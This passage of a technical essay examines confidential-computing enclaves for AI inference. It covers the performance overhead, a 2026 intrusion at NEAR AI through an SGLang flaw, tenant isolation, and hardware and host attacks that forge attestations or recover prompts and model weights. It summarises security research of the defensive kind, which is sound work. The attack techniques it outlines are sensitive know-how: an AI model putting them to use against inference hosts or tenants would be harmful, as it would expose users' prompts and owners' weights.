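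185 × (15.7 − 3.45) ≈ 2,270 microseconds, or 2.3 milliseconds

That matches the observed delay. With a batch of eight, each step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5, and output fell by a third. A larger batch takes longer to compute but needs about the same number of commands, so the delay matters less.

An operator can avoid most of the slowdown by recording a whole step as a single command. In a synthetic test, this cut it from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. SGLang had a different problem. It normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode made the GPU wait, which reduced output by 34% to 39%. After a software patch, the loss on a single GPU was usually around 1% or less.

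With several GPUs, the links between them need encryption too. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, produced about 1.5% less output with the confidential settings on when it ran on four B200s, and 3% less on eight. The loss reached 14% for short replies to longer prompts. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai and have an obvious interest in reporting small losses, but they published the large ones too, and they ran each comparison on the same machine, changing only the confidential settings. They assumed that the enclave was secure.

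### The breach at NEAR AI

NEAR AI sells access to open models inside enclaves and publishes the code and settings of its confidential service so that customers can check what is running. On November 8, 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, the program that handles the prompts, to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers. Because that program runs inside the enclave, the intruder didn't have to break the enclave's encryption.

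NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published the next day, says the intruder could have observed requests the server was processing, "including requests running in confidential mode". It doesn't say that the intruder did, or how many requests passed through the server that day.

The intruder also used the server to reach other parts of the company's systems, where they downloaded names, email addresses and some plan and balance details for about 100 users of Private Chat, a product that NEAR AI had already retired. They got into 18 AI agents on an older system outside the enclaves and took chat histories, settings and logs. Logs also exposed the access keys of two cloud customers. NEAR AI found no sign that anyone had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files. It replaced its credentials, fixed SGLang on every server and contacted the affected users.

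The company writes that confidential computing "protects data from the operator and the host", but not from a flaw in the software inside the enclave. *AMD SEV-SNP* likewise states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". If a customer had asked the server for an attestation during the attack, the server would probably have passed, because the measurement covers the software that the processor loaded at startup, and that was the genuine SGLang, including its flaw.

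Publishing the code didn't prevent the breach either. Customers can check published code to confirm that the operator hasn't added a hidden log. But an inference engine is large and changes every few weeks, and few customers could find a flaw that its own developers had missed.

An enclave can make an intruder harder to detect. Operators often look for hostile programs by examining a virtual machine's memory from outside, which an enclave is designed to block. *RealmEye* (2026) proposes a way to monitor Arm's confidential virtual machines, and considers an intruder who gets in over the network, hides their activity, and then steals the model's weights or alters its answers.

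### Why a shared enclave still needs walls inside

The hardware does not separate tenants within an enclave from one another. Tenants who share an engine there also share its prefix cache, batches and memory. A tenant can still time replies to test guesses about what others have sent, so the engine still needs a separate cache salt for each tenant. An enclave would not have prevented Cloudflare's leak either, because the hardware decrypts memory for the engine regardless of which tenant's data it contains.

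Apple adds some further separation. On Google Cloud, a dedicated process reads each incoming request first, so an attacker who takes over that process with hostile input can't immediately reach other people's requests. A separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys, and Apple regularly restarts the shared inference software to remove anything left behind. These measures would make an attack like the one on NEAR AI harder. But the process that runs the model needs access to the data of every request in its batch, so an intruder who reaches that process can see the data too.

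Giving each tenant its own enclave would remove the leaks between tenants inside the engine and limit a break-in like NEAR AI's to one customer's requests. The cost depends mostly on how busy the tenants are. Suppose a hundred tenants use MiniMax-M2.7, which needs four B200s per copy in Asad and Grunseid's setup, and each would keep a copy busy 5% of the time. If they share, five copies on 20 GPUs are enough, leaving aside spare capacity for busy hours. With separate enclaves, the provider needs 100 copies on 400 GPUs, or 20 times as many. For a tenant that keeps its own copy 80% busy, separation costs only 1.25 times as much as sharing. Confidential mode itself adds only a few percent.

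The provider could save GPUs by starting an enclave only when its tenant sends a request. At four bits per parameter, the model's weights take up about 115 gigabytes, or 29 per GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured confidential transfers to a GPU at between 3.5 and about 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 52 in normal mode. Loading the weights would take roughly three to eight seconds instead of half a second, and the virtual machine has to start and pass attestation first. A traveller waiting for an answer would notice the delay, but it would hardly matter for an overnight job.

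### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

The chipmakers assume that nobody tampers with the running hardware. In 2025, researchers did so with equipment they built from secondhand parts for under $1,000. Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the attack, which used an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing through.

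They could learn from encrypted data because the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same value written to the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes. An attacker who knows which values a program will write can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted bytes to values. Suppose a program signs a message using a secret number, which it processes two bits at a time, fetching one of four table entries for each pair. The attacker has seen the encrypted entries and labels them P for 00, Q for 01, R for 10 and S for 11. If the program then fetches R, P and S, the secret number begins 10 00 11. In the signature scheme these processors use, anyone who learns this number for one signature can calculate the signing key.

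The researchers used this method on a fully updated machine to extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on. They could then sign a report for any software, including software running outside an enclave. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer would have seen valid reports for both the processor and the GPU while the operator read every prompt.

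Intel (2025) replied that its products are not designed to protect against physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. A complete fix would need new hardware anyway. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers changed the encryption with every write, but they supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. The server versions dropped the changing encryption to support up to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for better hardware unrealistic.

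The makers' position is reasonable for a guarded data center, where an attacker would need an insider to open the server. It offers little reassurance to customers of networks that anyone with the right processor can join, because each machine's owner can attach whatever they like to it. Chuang and colleagues report that some of these networks have begun to verify where a machine is, or to accept only processors known to be in secure buildings. Apple's ledger of machines also helps here.

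Later attacks can change data as well as read it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops some writes to memory. The processor later reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and can't detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the team used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debugging mode and forge attestations. The device runs at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install.

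Two other attacks from 2026 need no equipment, which makes them more troubling for cloud customers, because enclaves are meant to shut out the operator's software. *Mior* (2026) targets AMD's SEV-SNP. At startup, AMD's security processor fills in a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. A hostile host can redirect those writes to a device it controls. The device returns the expected values, so the startup checks pass even though the real table is empty. The host can then read and change protected memory, or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from traces left in an AMD processor's cache. Google's 2025 design uses SEV-SNP for its ordinary processors, so it depends on AMD's fixes and on Google's own limits on who can control a host.

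The pattern of memory reads can also reveal text. Some engines save time by loading only the weights each token needs, so the weights they read depend on the text. *SparSEEty* (2026) recovered prompts and replies by watching these reads in enclaves on ordinary processors, but left confidential GPUs for later work. When another team reported that a hostile host could infer data from TDX machines, Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) answered that software inside the enclave can prevent this by following Intel's guidelines. Following them could require an inference engine to give up some of the shortcuts that make it fast.

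### Hiding the weights from the host

An enclave can also protect a model's owner from the host. The owner delivers encrypted weights and releases the key only after checking the attestation. The tenant can check the same attestation to make sure the owner hasn't added code to save prompts. The owner can publish the code for this check and still keep the weights secret.

Forged attestations are especially dangerous for model weights. A host that fakes one report receives the key and can keep the weights permanently, whereas a tenant who discovers the fraud can at least stop sending prompts. An intruder inside the enclave could also copy the weights, although NEAR AI's models are open, so copying them would have done little harm.

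Before confidential GPUs were common, some designs kept only part of the work in an enclave and hid the rest with secret rearrangements and noise, much as a tenant does in Symbiosis. To save time, they prepared a small set of secret noise patterns in advance and reused them in combination. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) showed that this reuse defeats the protection. Its attack recovered the secrets of one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in about six minutes, and the paper reports that the attack scales to models with 405 billion parameters. A second attack let the host alter results undetected. Confidential GPUs let an owner put the whole model inside the enclave for a modest slowdown, so there is now much less reason to use these partial designs.

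### Computing without decrypting

In principle, a tenant could avoid trusting the hardware by never sending it readable text. With fully homomorphic encryption, a server calculates on encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted answer that only the tenant can open. In multi-party computation, several companies each work on a scrambled share of the data, and none can read the data unless enough of them cooperate.

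Multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption are both far too slow for large models. According to *RealmEye*, BumbleBee, a multi-party system built for this type of model, runs several hundred times slower than ordinary computation. At 300 times slower, a two-second reply would take ten minutes. Homomorphic encryption is even further from practical speed. Anderson and colleagues put it "many orders of magnitude" from the speed that AI inference needs. Both methods can already handle small tasks such as producing a digital signature, but the auditors estimate that running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks.
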